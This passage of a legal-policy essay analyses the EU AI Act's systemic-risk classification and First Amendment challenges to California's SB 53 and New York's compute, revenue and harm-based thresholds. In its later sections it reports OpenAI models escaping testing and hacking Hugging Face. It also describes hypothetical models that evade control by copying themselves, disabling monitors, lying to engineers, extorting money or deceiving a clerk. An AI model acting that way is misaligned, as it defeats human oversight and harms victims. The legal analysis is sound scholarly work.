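| (c) Computation used for training, or related figures such as cost, time and energy | Input |
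| (d) Kinds of data the model takes in and produces, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for each kind | Mostly capability |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including the number of tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use | Capability |
| (f) High impact on the EU market because of reach, presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access | Reach |
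| (g) Number of registered end users | Reach |

The annex gives the criteria no weights and sets no passing score, so the European Commission makes an overall assessment. For the models that usually underlie AI agents, the Commission considers that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. In a separate Q&A, it also accepts that a model behind the state of the art may pose systemic risks through its reach, its scalability or its "scaffolding", the software that developers build around a model to let it do more.

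Biological sequences are the only thing resembling a scientific subject that the annex mentions. A model must be general-purpose before either route applies, so this reference does not bring in every biology model. A specialised protein-design model would probably fall outside both California's law and this part of the Act.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

The procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page starts with the provider. It must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Take a company that plans to spend 8 × 10^24 operations on pretraining, 1.5 × 10^24 on generating synthetic data and 2.5 × 10^24 on fine-tuning:

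8 × 10^24 + 1.5 × 10^24 + 2.5 × 10^24 = 1.2 × 10^25

Pretraining alone would leave the model under the threshold, but the planned total exceeds it. The European Commission expects providers to make this estimate before the large pretraining run starts, so the company would have to notify the Commission before the model exists. The company must give the estimate to two significant digits and explain the calculation.

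The company may then argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. It can try to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, using actual benchmark scores or forecasts from smaller training runs, together with details such as the model's design and training data. Or it can concede the capabilities and argue that specific characteristics of the model prevent systemic risk. The company bears the burden, and the Commission will ask whether the evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question.

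A provider cannot remove its model from the systemic-risk class by adding safeguards. If it trains the model to refuse questions about weapons, the Commission will treat the refusals as a way of reducing the risk and keep the model in the class. The classification therefore depends on what the model is able to do, even if the provider never lets customers use that ability.

The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission must let the provider see a draft decision and respond, and it must give reasons. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

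The Commission can also start the process itself. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission may designate the model and impose a fine, and the duties apply from when the model met the condition. It can also designate a model under Annex XIII, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In that case the duties begin when the provider learns of the decision.

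A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for reassessment after six months. It must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model counts as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. California and New York leave this case unclear. In the earlier example, a firm used 2 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a model that had taken 9 × 10^25. That is about 22 percent, so the firm would not normally become the provider of a new model.

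### Enforcement and the ageing threshold

Providers have had duties under these rules since August 2, 2025, though those with models on the market before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can now request information, demand access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce risks, have a model withdrawn from the market, or fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

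The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal information requests on August 24. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties, so the office already treats some models as posing systemic risk. The Commission does not appear to have announced any designation by early December 2026, but a model that falls within the first route does not need one. Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to publish a list of all models with systemic risk, subject to protection for trade secrets.

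The threshold is still 10^25 floating-point operations. EU legislators amended other parts of the Act in July 2026, but the European Commission's consolidated text of July 27 shows no change to Article 51. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and must do so under Article 51(3) when necessary to reflect the state of the art. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the computing threshold among the year's priorities and set aside work on the systemic-risk criteria.

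By April the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months. As more models pass it, the threshold becomes less useful for identifying which ones match the leading models. Unless the Commission raises it, a provider whose model has fallen well behind must prove that in a rebuttal and fulfill its duties in the meantime.

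### Which harms count

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, gives an open-ended list of examples of systemic risks, whereas the American laws name three kinds of incident. Several of the examples resemble the American ones: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and loss of human control. The recital also covers major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

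The recital also covers risks that the American definitions do not. Systemic risks can include negative effects on democratic processes and "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content", as well as harmful bias, damage to privacy and the facilitation of disinformation. The European Commission gives "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" as an example of how systemic risk can appear.

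The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns this broad language into a shorter list. Providers may sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act, or they may comply in another way. Its chapter on safety and security requires signatories to assess four specified risks for each model in the class:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including help for attackers with weapons development.
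- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, including help with finding and exploiting software flaws.
- Harmful manipulation, in which a model enables someone to distort what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

California and New York have counterparts to the first three risks but not to harmful manipulation. The four risks do not include false or discriminatory content as a separate item, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

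### How European courts would review the Act

A provider that objects to these rules on free speech grounds must rely on European law. Article 11 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information and ideas without interference by public authority. It binds the EU's institutions, and companies can invoke it before the EU courts. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty that binds all the EU's member states, contains a similar right. The EU has not joined the Convention, but Charter rights that correspond to Convention rights have the same meaning and scope.

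Both the Charter and the Convention allow restrictions on freedom of expression. Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, a restriction must have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right. It must also genuinely serve a public interest or protect other people's rights, and go no further than necessary. Lawyers call this a proportionality test. Article 10 of the Convention similarly requires a restriction to be lawful, to serve one of the aims listed in the article, and to be "necessary in a democratic society".

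A US court that finds a law content-based will usually apply strict scrutiny, while a European court applies the same proportionality test whether or not the law is content-based. Content can still affect the result, because European judges give governments little room to restrict political debate and more room to regulate commercial speech.

In *Philip Morris Brands* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that protecting health justified a ban on certain claims on tobacco packaging, even accurate ones. That is hard to reconcile with Kennedy's rejection of Vermont's public health defence in *Sorrell*. In *RT France v Council* (2022), the EU's General Court upheld a temporary broadcasting ban on a Russian state-funded channel after the invasion of Ukraine. The ban singled out a speaker because of its propaganda, and the court found it proportionate.

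EU legislators can therefore write openly content-based rules for AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendments to the Act, bans the supply of AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented. It also bans the supply of systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards.

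A court is therefore unlikely to strike down the AI Act's classification rules solely because recital 110 mentions "false content". A provider would have a stronger case against a specific order, such as one from the Commission to make a model refuse a category of lawful political questions. The provider could argue that the order was unnecessary because a narrower safeguard would work, or that the definition of systemic risk was too vague to provide a legal basis.

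### Copying the EU wording into American law

If a US state enacted each of these elements as its own law, the 10^25 presumption would be among the safest from a free speech challenge because it only counts arithmetic operations. The European Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models would be less safe because it applies to models that generate language, which the Commission explained can use it to "communicate, store knowledge, and reason". A state that adopted this criterion and explanation would not be choosing among topics, so the rule would probably still be content-neutral. But the state would be admitting that it regulates these models partly because they communicate, which supports the first premise of the relabelling argument. It could avoid that admission by using California's phrase "generality of output" instead.

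A test that covers models matching the most advanced ones is also content-neutral on its face, because a model could qualify by writing software, proving theorems or translating novels. The choice of benchmarks could undermine that neutrality. A challenger would have difficulty finding a disfavoured subject if a state agency ranked models on a broad mixture of tasks, but ranking them on how well they answer virology questions, or how often they change voters' minds, would make the test depend on subject matter. The state would also face a vagueness challenge, because American courts demand more precision from laws that affect speech and a developer cannot look up a threshold that moves with its competitors' models.

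The Commission's refusal to consider safeguards would help the state against a free speech challenge. If coverage depends only on what a model can do, a developer cannot escape it by making the model decline certain topics, so the law does not reward developers for restricting what their models say. The drawback is that the law also covers developers whose models never give the public a dangerous answer.

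Most of the criteria in Annex XIII concern size, computing power, autonomy and tools, and these offer little basis for a free speech challenge. The "quality" of training data is more open to challenge. An official could judge quality by counting duplicates and errors or by deciding which sources deserve trust, and the second method would involve judging what the texts say. The mention of biological sequences comes closer to singling out a subject, although a state could defend it as describing a type of data, much as a law might distinguish video from text.

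The criteria on reach raise a different problem, because adding duties once a model has many users singles out those with the largest audiences. The tax in *Minneapolis Star* (1983), the ink and paper case that Kennedy cited in *Sorrell*, similarly fell on only a few big newspapers because its exemption was so large. The state would need to show that wide use increases physical or economic danger, for instance because one flaw could affect thousands of businesses at once.

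**Designation.** American courts distrust laws that let officials use open-ended criteria to decide who may speak, because officials can use that discretion to punish opinions. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a newspaper to challenge a mayor's broad discretion over permits for news racks. The comparison is imperfect because designation under the AI Act leads to duties and does not by itself prevent a model's release. A developer would still object to the Act's seven unweighted criteria, particularly if its model was designated after publicity about the model's political answers.

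The rebuttal would add to the free speech difficulty. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court held that California could not require taxpayers seeking a tax exemption to prove that they had not engaged in criminal advocacy. The EU definition of systemic risk, read with recital 110, could similarly require a developer to persuade an official that its model will not spread disinformation. Requiring a developer to prove how much computing power it used or how its model scored does not raise this concern.

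An American court would almost certainly read Recital 110's phrase about illegal, false or discriminatory content as content-based, because applying it requires examining the content of a model's answers. Some illegal content, such as true threats, lies outside constitutional protection, so a state could keep part of that category. But speech doesn't generally lose protection because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours. The word "discriminatory" is even harder to defend if it covers offensive opinions, since the Court held in *Matal v. Tam* (2017) that denying registration to disparaging trademarks was viewpoint discrimination.

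Moving the phrase into a preamble would not remove the risk. A challenger would use a copied recital as the Court in *Sorrell* used Vermont's findings, even if the law's coverage trigger only counted operations. The state could answer that weapons and cyberattacks justify the trigger without reference to false content, but the law's own stated reasons would count against that argument.

**Harmful manipulation** is the element closest to the Vermont law. A rule that treats a model as dangerous because it changes people's beliefs targets the effect of speech on its audience, as Vermont's did. A duty only to assess the risk would burden speech less than Vermont's restriction did, but it would still choose what to assess based on the power to persuade. A narrower rule against using models for fraud or impersonation would have a better chance of surviving a challenge, because those harms depend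 on deceiving someone for gain or posing as someone else. That rule would not cover the lawful but highly effective political persuasion that the EU code includes.

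## Can a threshold of computing power or revenue be attacked as a speech rule?

California and New York use thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in revenue to determine which companies have duties under their laws. The thresholds do not themselves require a company to say or withhold anything. A developer could still challenge them by arguing that training a large model is itself speech, or that lawmakers used a neutral number to single out certain content or speakers.

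### Are model weights speech?

Michel Paradis, a lawyer and lecturer at Columbia Law School, argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024) that a law that applies to language models because of their size regulates pure speech. He wrote the paper while California was considering SB 1047. He reasons that the books, articles and posts in a training set are speech, and that people exercise editorial judgment when they decide what goes into the set and how heavily each part counts. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which a Supreme Court majority explained that a social media company engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts according to its own standards.

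The weights encode the collection, so in his view they deserve at least as much protection as its contents. He would give less protection to a model's algorithms, the instructions a computer carries out on the weights, because courts have usually applied only intermediate scrutiny to rules on sharing instructions.

Law professors Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein disagree. In a passage that Paradis quotes, they write that weights "will almost never be the expression of any human being". A machine produces them and nobody can read them. Leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin interpreting a medium-sized model.

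Paradis replies that nobody can read the etchings on a CD-ROM either, and that the First Amendment protects music even though it has no literal meaning. But a disc reproduces a work that someone made, while the same set of weights can produce arguments on both sides of a question. Paradis accepts that weights abstract their source material much further than a disc does, but he finds nothing in existing case law that makes that difference legally significant.

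Paradis also imagines a model trained only on Fox News transcripts, which would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. The example shows that a choice of training data can express a point of view, which would help a developer challenge a law about which texts to use. It helps much less against SB 53, because either model could be trained with more or fewer than 10^26 operations.

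Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, rank the parts of a model in the opposite order, expecting courts to protect algorithms but probably not weights. They discuss *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about export licensing rules that prevented Daniel Bernstein from freely publishing an encryption program. The judges accepted that source code, which programmers write and read, can express ideas. Mark and Scher read the appeal ruling as denying the same protection to object code, the version meant for machines. Weights look more like object code, since people neither write nor read them. But *Bernstein* is weak authority for either side, because the Ninth Circuit confined its ruling to source code, left object code undecided, and later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

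Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argues in *AI + 1A* (2026) that human expression lies in the choices a company makes when it selects training data, sets training goals and adjusts its model to decline some requests. He compares these choices to organising a parade, and considers it enough that a human choice exists somewhere along the chain. But he is mainly defending outputs, and he accepts that the state may regulate an AI company's data practices, cybersecurity and energy use. A count of arithmetic operations is closer to a measure of energy use than to an editorial choice, so even his theory offers little against the computing threshold itself.

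In August 2026, a federal judge in California rejected a similar argument about human choices. TikTok, Meta and Google had challenged SB 976, a state law that restricts certain social media feeds for minors unless a parent consents. The law covers feeds in which software selects posts using data about the user. Judge Edward Davila held in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the companies had not shown their personalised feeds to be expressive. Their employees had chosen a goal, such as keeping users engaged, but software then predicted what each user would like without regard to what the posts meant. Davila compared the resulting feed to a mirror of the user's own interests.

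The companies also cited *Sorrell*, because the drug sales representatives in that case had used data to tailor their pitch. Davila answered that the representatives already had a message, whereas a personalised feed could contain anything. His reasoning helps a state argue that a rule on how software works does not regulate speech merely because the software handles speech.

The decision is preliminary, and Davila noted that further evidence could change the outcome. He also contrasted the feeds with content moderation, which he considered expressive. In moderation, companies write down what they disapprove of and remove it. Training a language model involves something like both activities. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, which a court could compare to predicting what a user will watch. Later, developers train it to follow rules about what it should refuse,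 and these look more like a company's moderation standards. SB 53 counts the computing operations from both stages, regardless of what the developer's rules say.

Even if a court accepted that weights are speech, it would not necessarily apply strict scrutiny. Paradis compares a limit on a model's size to a limit on an image's resolution and assumes that both need strict scrutiny. But in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court applied a form of intermediate scrutiny to New York City's control of concert volume in Central Park, even though the First Amendment protects music. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Court struck down a content-based sign code but named size, building materials and lighting as features that have nothing to do with a sign's message.

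If a court held that weights are not speech, the developer could turn to *Sorrell*'s ink argument. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court said that a law based on non-expressive activity can require heightened scrutiny if it inevitably singles out people engaged in expression, and cited *Minneapolis Star*, the ink and paper tax case, as an example. The developer could argue that SB 53 does this because it counts computing only when it goes into a general-purpose model. A weather agency that used 10^26 operations to train a specialised forecasting model would fall outside the law, while a company that used as many to train a chatbot would be covered. The state would answer that general-purpose models also write software and operate machines, so the category is not a stand-in for speech.

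In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court acknowledged that it had no clear framework for deciding when a rule on non-expressive activity needs heightened review because it disproportionately burdens speakers. The Court assumed without deciding that the law in that case needed such review.

### The purpose behind a neutral count

A count of operations is neutral on its face, so a developer challenging the law would focus on the legislature's reasons. SB 53's findings name AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and the developer could cite them as the Court cited Vermont's findings in *Sorrell*. The developer would argue that California wanted to regulate models that can explain how to make a pathogen, and used computing power as a proxy for that knowledge.

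Vermont's statute singled out marketing in its text, and the findings only confirmed this. California's coverage trigger names no subject, so a challenger would have to use the findings to show that a rule neutral on its face is content-based. *Reed* treats such a rule as content-based if the state cannot justify it without reference to content, or if the state adopted it because it disagreed with the message. Disagreement would be hard to show, because California did not take one side of an argument as Vermont had. The dispute would therefore be mostly about whether the state can justify the law without reference to content.

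*Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) shows that a court can treat a rule as content-neutral even when some of the legislature's findings praise particular content. Congress had required cable operators to carry local broadcast stations, and its findings praised the stations' local news and educational programmes. Four justices took this praise as proof that Congress preferred certain content. Kennedy's majority opinion, written 17 years before *Sorrell*, held that Congress mainly wanted to preserve free television for households without cable, and treated the rules as content-neutral.

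The closest precedent is *TikTok v. Garland*. A 2024 federal law effectively barred TikTok from operating in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The government argued that China could use the app to collect data on 170 million American users and to secretly manipulate what they saw. TikTok argued that the second reason concerned content and made the whole law content-based. The Supreme Court held that TikTok lost even under its own proposed test for laws with mixed reasons, because the record showed that Congress would have passed the law for the data reason alone. The Court therefore did not decide which test governs such laws. It applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law without dissent.

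California could likewise argue that it would have adopted the 10^26 threshold even if it had never considered biological attacks. Two of the three kinds of catastrophic incident in SB 53 concern things a model does: committing a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful supervision, and evading control. A legislature worried only about those incidents would still have had reason to start with the largest training runs.

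However, the neutral reason in *TikTok*, concern about the collection of personal data, was separate from what users watched or said. Hacking is harder to separate from information, since a model can break into a server itself or teach a person how to do it. SB 53's definition helps the state because it covers only attacks carried out without meaningful human supervision, but a challenger could reply that the finding about hacking has no such limit. The Court in *TikTok* also deferred to Congress on national security and warned that its analysis was narrow. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, had serious reservations about calling the law content-neutral.

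*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes a different purpose, generating evidence about AI risks so that governments can make better policy later. That purpose doesn't favor any side of a debate, so it would help the state defend its coverage trigger. But it also means that the law exists to obtain information from developers, which a challenger could use against the publishing duties.

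### Does a revenue line single out speakers?

Courts have long been suspicious of laws that burden only the largest publishers. In *Grosjean v. American Press* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana tax on the advertising receipts of newspapers with a circulation above 20,000 a week. The tax applied to thirteen newspapers, twelve of which had opposed Huey Long, the state's dominant politician.

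Minnesota had no comparable grudge when it began taxing paper and ink in 1971. In 1974 it exempted the first $100,000 worth that a publication used each year. Only 11 publishers owed anything that year, and one of them, the Minneapolis Star and Tribune Company, paid about two thirds of the total. In *Minneapolis Star*, the Court found no sign of a censorial motive apart from the tax's structure, but it struck the tax down because it singled out the press and, within the press, targeted a small group. Minnesota defended the exemption as a way of helping small publishers, but the Court thought that a tax paid by so few looked more like a penalty on the largest.

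SB 53 has a similar structure, because its $500 million revenue threshold puts the heavier duties only on the richest companies. A challenger would want to know which companies were excluded when legislators raised the threshold from $100 million, and why.

California's line depends on a corporate group's total revenue, whatever its source, while Minnesota's exemption depended on how much ink and paper a publication used, and so on how much it printed. The Court has also narrowed the rule against unequal treatment. In *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), it let Arkansas extend its general sales tax to cable television while exempting newspapers, explaining that taxing speakers differently does not by itself violate the First Amendment unless the tax targets particular ideas or threatens to suppress them. *Leathers* does not fully protect SB 53, however, because Arkansas taxed most goods and many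 services, while SB 53's duties apply only to AI developers.

Under the more general rule in *Turner*, speaker-based laws need strict scrutiny when they reflect the government's preference for what some speakers say or its aversion to what others say. Cable systems with fewer than 300 subscribers were largely exempt from the carriage rules, and Kennedy did not treat that as a choice among messages. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit used similar reasoning to accept the size threshold in a Texas content moderation law, which covered only social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States. The Supreme Court vacated that judgment in *Moody* without ruling on the threshold.

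But Kennedy also distinguished the newspaper taxes on grounds that help California less. The carriage rules applied to almost every cable system in the country, and they responded to a special characteristic of cable, the operator's control over which channels reach a subscriber. The heavier duties in SB 53 apply to only a few companies, so the state would need to identify a special characteristic that justifies treating them differently.

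A computing power threshold is easier to justify than a revenue threshold, because a model trained at that scale may have abilities that smaller models lack. Revenue does not change what a model can do, so the state would have to defend the revenue threshold as a measure of which developers can afford to write and maintain a safety framework. That reason is unrelated to any developer's message, and under *Turner* it should usually be enough to avoid strict scrutiny. A developer could overcome it with evidence that legislators chose the revenue figure to reach companies whose models gave answers the legislators disliked.

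### What the neutral number misses

A threshold that is hard to attack in court can still be a poor measure of danger. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the company's Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so Kaplan's figure would be less significant for the statute if it covered only pretraining. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). The figure and the statute therefore appear to cover much the same work.

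Anthropic could still be a frontier developer, because a single model above the threshold is enough. But the duties to publish a transparency report and risk assessments on release apply only to frontier models, and the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident also require a frontier model. A covered company could therefore release a highly capable model without those reports if it trained the model efficiently enough to stay below the threshold. A competitor that never crossed the threshold would have no duties under the law.

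The gap grows as training methods improve. Suppose a capability requires 1.5 × 10^26 operations this year, and better methods cut the requirement to a third by next year:

1.5 × 10^26 ÷ 3 = 5 × 10^25

The new model can do the same things with half the operations SB 53 requires for coverage. backslashN sees a similar problem for international agreements that would rely on monitoring computing power.

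Legislators could lower the threshold without making it less neutral. The EU's presumption already starts at 10^25. But a lower threshold also covers models well behind the frontier, and legislators would have to keep lowering it to keep up with the technology.

Lawmakers could instead use a measure of what training achieved. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies set limits for themselves using pretraining loss along with other measurements. Loss measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and lower is better. A legal threshold based on loss over a broad sample of text would favour no topic, so it would carry little free speech risk. It would also reflect improvements in pretraining that a count of operations misses.

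As Kaplan points out, however, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. Outsiders would also struggle to check a model's loss without access to the model, and the California Department of Technology must aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify.

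Events have added to the pressure for a law based on what models do. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed the law but then asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The law's definition of a reportable loss of control requires an injury, which could explain why it did not cover the hack even if the models were above the computing threshold. Still, legislators who want to cover both efficient models and escaped ones have an obvious reason to write dangerous capabilities into the law.

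A definition based on capability would give a challenger evidence that a count of operations does not provide. An examiner can test whether a model can break into a server by watching what happens to the server, but to test whether it can give expert help with a pathogen, the examiner has to read its answers and judge whether they are correct and useful. If coverage depended on that judgment, the law would apply to a model because of the information in its answers, and a developer could show this from the statute's text without proving anything about the legislature's motives.

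## Does defining risk by harm turn a safety law into a rule about information?

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" partly by deaths and property damage, which can be counted without reading a model's answers. But the definition also requires the model to do one of three things, and one of these, giving expert-level help with a weapon, usually means supplying information. New York's law copies the definition, so the same analysis applies to it.

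California's definition is open to a free speech challenge mostly because of the limits that narrow it. The legislature listed particular incidents and excluded publicly available information, so applying the definition sometimes requires reading what a model wrote. A law covering any model that materially contributes to 50 deaths would not depend on what the model wrote, but it would cover many more kinds of accident.

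### When does reading a message make a rule content-based?

Courts often decide whether a rule is content-based by asking what an official must examine to enforce it. The Supreme Court noted in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), a case about buffer zones around abortion clinics, that a rule is content-based if enforcing it requires examining a message's content, according to Midpage's *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising of Austin, LLC* (2022). The *Austin* decision limited that test. Austin, Texas, restricted signs advertising something located elsewhere more tightly than signs about the premises where they stood. Inspectors had to read a sign to know which rules applied, but the majority held that they read it only to draw neutral lines based on location.

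According to Haynes Boone's *Sign Ordinances and the First Amendment*, the majority also accepted that a rule is not content-based merely because an official must work out a message's function or purpose, unless the rule is a subtle way of controlling content. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, called this an arbitrary exception. A developer who shows that someone must read a model's answers to apply SB 53 therefore has good evidence that the law is content-based, but must still show that the legislature drew its line based on what the answers convey.

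| Part of the definition | What an assessor examines | Does it depend on what the model says? |
|---|---|---|
| Developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model | The developer's activities | No |
| Material contribution to the harm | The causal link | Only if the model contributed by giving advice |
| More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Casualties, losses and their origin | No |
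| Expert-level assistance with a weapon | The quality and usefulness of the help | Usually |
| Unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime | What the model did and who supervised it | Rarely |
| Evading control | Whether people could still direct or stop the model | Rarely |
| Exclusion for public information | The model's answers and existing publications | Yes |
| Exclusion for lawful federal activity | Who acted, and whether lawfully | No, but it depends on who acts |
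| Exclusion for harm involving other software | Which program contributed to the harm | Only if the model contributed by giving advice |

### Expert-level help with a weapon

Whether the weapons clause applies depends on both the subject of a model's answers and the quality of the information in them. Equally expert help with tax law would not count. A chatbot usually helps by providing information, though a model might also help by ordering supplies or operating laboratory equipment.

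*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is the developer's best precedent here. The case concerned a federal statute that makes it a crime to knowingly give a designated foreign terrorist organisation "material support", which includes money, "training" and "expert advice or assistance". According to *The Supreme Court, Material Support, and the Lasting Impact of Holder*, Congress defined training as teaching "designed to impart a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge", and expert advice as advice derived from scientific, technical or other specialised knowledge.

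According to Gillman, Graber and Whittington, the plaintiffs in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* wanted to teach two designated terrorist groups, the Kurdistan Workers' Party and Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers, to use international law and petition the United Nations. They sued because they feared prosecution. The government argued that the statute regulated conduct and needed only intermediate scrutiny.

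Chief Justice John Roberts rejected that argument. He wrote that whether the plaintiffs could speak to the groups "depends on what they say". The statute barred them from imparting a specific skill or specialised advice but not from sharing general knowledge. SB 53 similarly covers expert-level assistance but not information that is already public.

The Court nevertheless upheld the ban by six votes to three. Roberts stressed that the ban covered only speech directed to, or coordinated with, groups the speaker knew to be terrorist organisations, and that people could still speak independently about those groups as they wished. He also deferred to the conclusion of Congress and the State Department that any contribution to such groups furthers terrorism. He reasoned that even lessons in peaceful negotiation could help a group buy time for new attacks, and that because the law was preventive,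 the government did not have to prove every link between a lesson and an attack. Breyer, in dissent, found no specific evidence that teaching people to petition the United Nations would lead to violence.

A court could distinguish SB 53 from *Holder* in California's favor, because SB 53 forbids no answer, whereas Congress had made the speech in *Holder* a crime, and because expert help with a weapon is much closer to mass death than a lesson in international law is. Another difference helps a challenger. The speakers in *Holder* knew whom they were advising, but SB 53's definition doesn't depend on who is asking, so an assessment of a model's weapons knowledge covers answers that vaccine researchers or arms inspectors might also want.

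California would probably rely on the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Mak* (2012). Chi Mak, an engineer at a Navy contractor, gave his brother encrypted files about making warships and submarines quieter, which federal agents seized before the brother boarded a flight to Hong Kong. Arms-export rules require a licence to export "technical data", meaning information needed to design, build, operate or repair military equipment. Mak argued that this definition was content-based. The court disagreed because the rules defined the data by "its function and not its viewpoint". It applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld his conviction. In an earlier case, the same court had reasoned that controlling arms exports would achieve little if people could freely export the blueprints.

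SB 53's weapons clause also describes information by its function, and federal judges in California must follow the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Mak* unless later Supreme Court decisions have undermined it. *Mak* is vulnerable on that point because the judges treated the government's reasons as the main question. Three years later, *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* held that a law that is content-based on its face needs strict scrutiny whatever its motive, and warned that defining speech by its function or purpose can make a law content-based. The judges in *Mak* had also looked only for plain error, because Mak had not raised the First Amendment at trial. After *Reed*, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2015) argued in a case about computer files for making guns that the export rules were content-based, too broad and too vague.

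*Austin* later qualified *Reed*'s warning about function, so a court could still follow *Mak*. But a rule that is neutral among viewpoints can still depend on subject matter, and the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *Mak* did not clearly separate viewpoint from subject matter. The developer's argument that the weapons clause is content-based is the stronger one when the help consists entirely of written answers.

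### Crimes, cyberattacks and escape

An investigator can usually identify a cyberattack from what happened to the victim's computers, and whether the model acted without meaningful supervision depends on what people did. The clause applies equally to breaking into a newspaper's server and a bank's, so it does not single out particular messages.

Two of the listed crimes can be committed by speaking, but a challenger would gain little from this part of the clause. A model might extort money by threatening to release stolen files, or commit theft by false pretense by persuading an accounts clerk that it is a supplier. An investigator would have to read those messages, but the law would cover the threat or lie because it was used to take money. In *Chiles*, the Supreme Court also listed fraud among the few traditional categories of speech that legislatures may restrict without automatically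 triggering strict scrutiny.

"Evading control" also describes a result, such as a model copying itself to an outside computer or disabling the program that monitors it. If the model lies to an engineer in the process, someone may need to read the lie to understand what happened, but the clause applies equally if the model escapes without writing to anyone.

Legislative history slightly helps the developer. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators, described all three kinds of incident as capabilities that once required expert-level knowledge. A challenger could quote this to argue that California was regulating knowledge throughout. However, the committee also explained that models can find and exploit software flaws with little or no human prompting. That concern is about what models can do, and the enacted wording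 requires the model to carry out the attack.

### The exclusion for public information

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the exclusion for information already public in "substantially similar form" among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. The exclusion fits a recommendation from the experts Newsom had convened that policymakers focus on "marginal risk", the danger that models add beyond that of older technologies such as search engines. In the committee's example, a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model could combine that information and guide the person through making a new pathogen.

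Applying the exclusion requires comparing a model's output with public sources. Suppose a model produces a plan that nobody has published, but each of its twenty steps appears in a different journal article. The committee's example suggests that the articles do not contain the plan in "substantially similar form", because the model combined the information. If a court found the articles similar enough, the exclusion would remove much of what the weapons clause covers. SB 53 also does not explain when information is "publicly accessible", whereas the export rules in *Mak* listed qualifying sources, including bookstores, public libraries, patents and open conferences.

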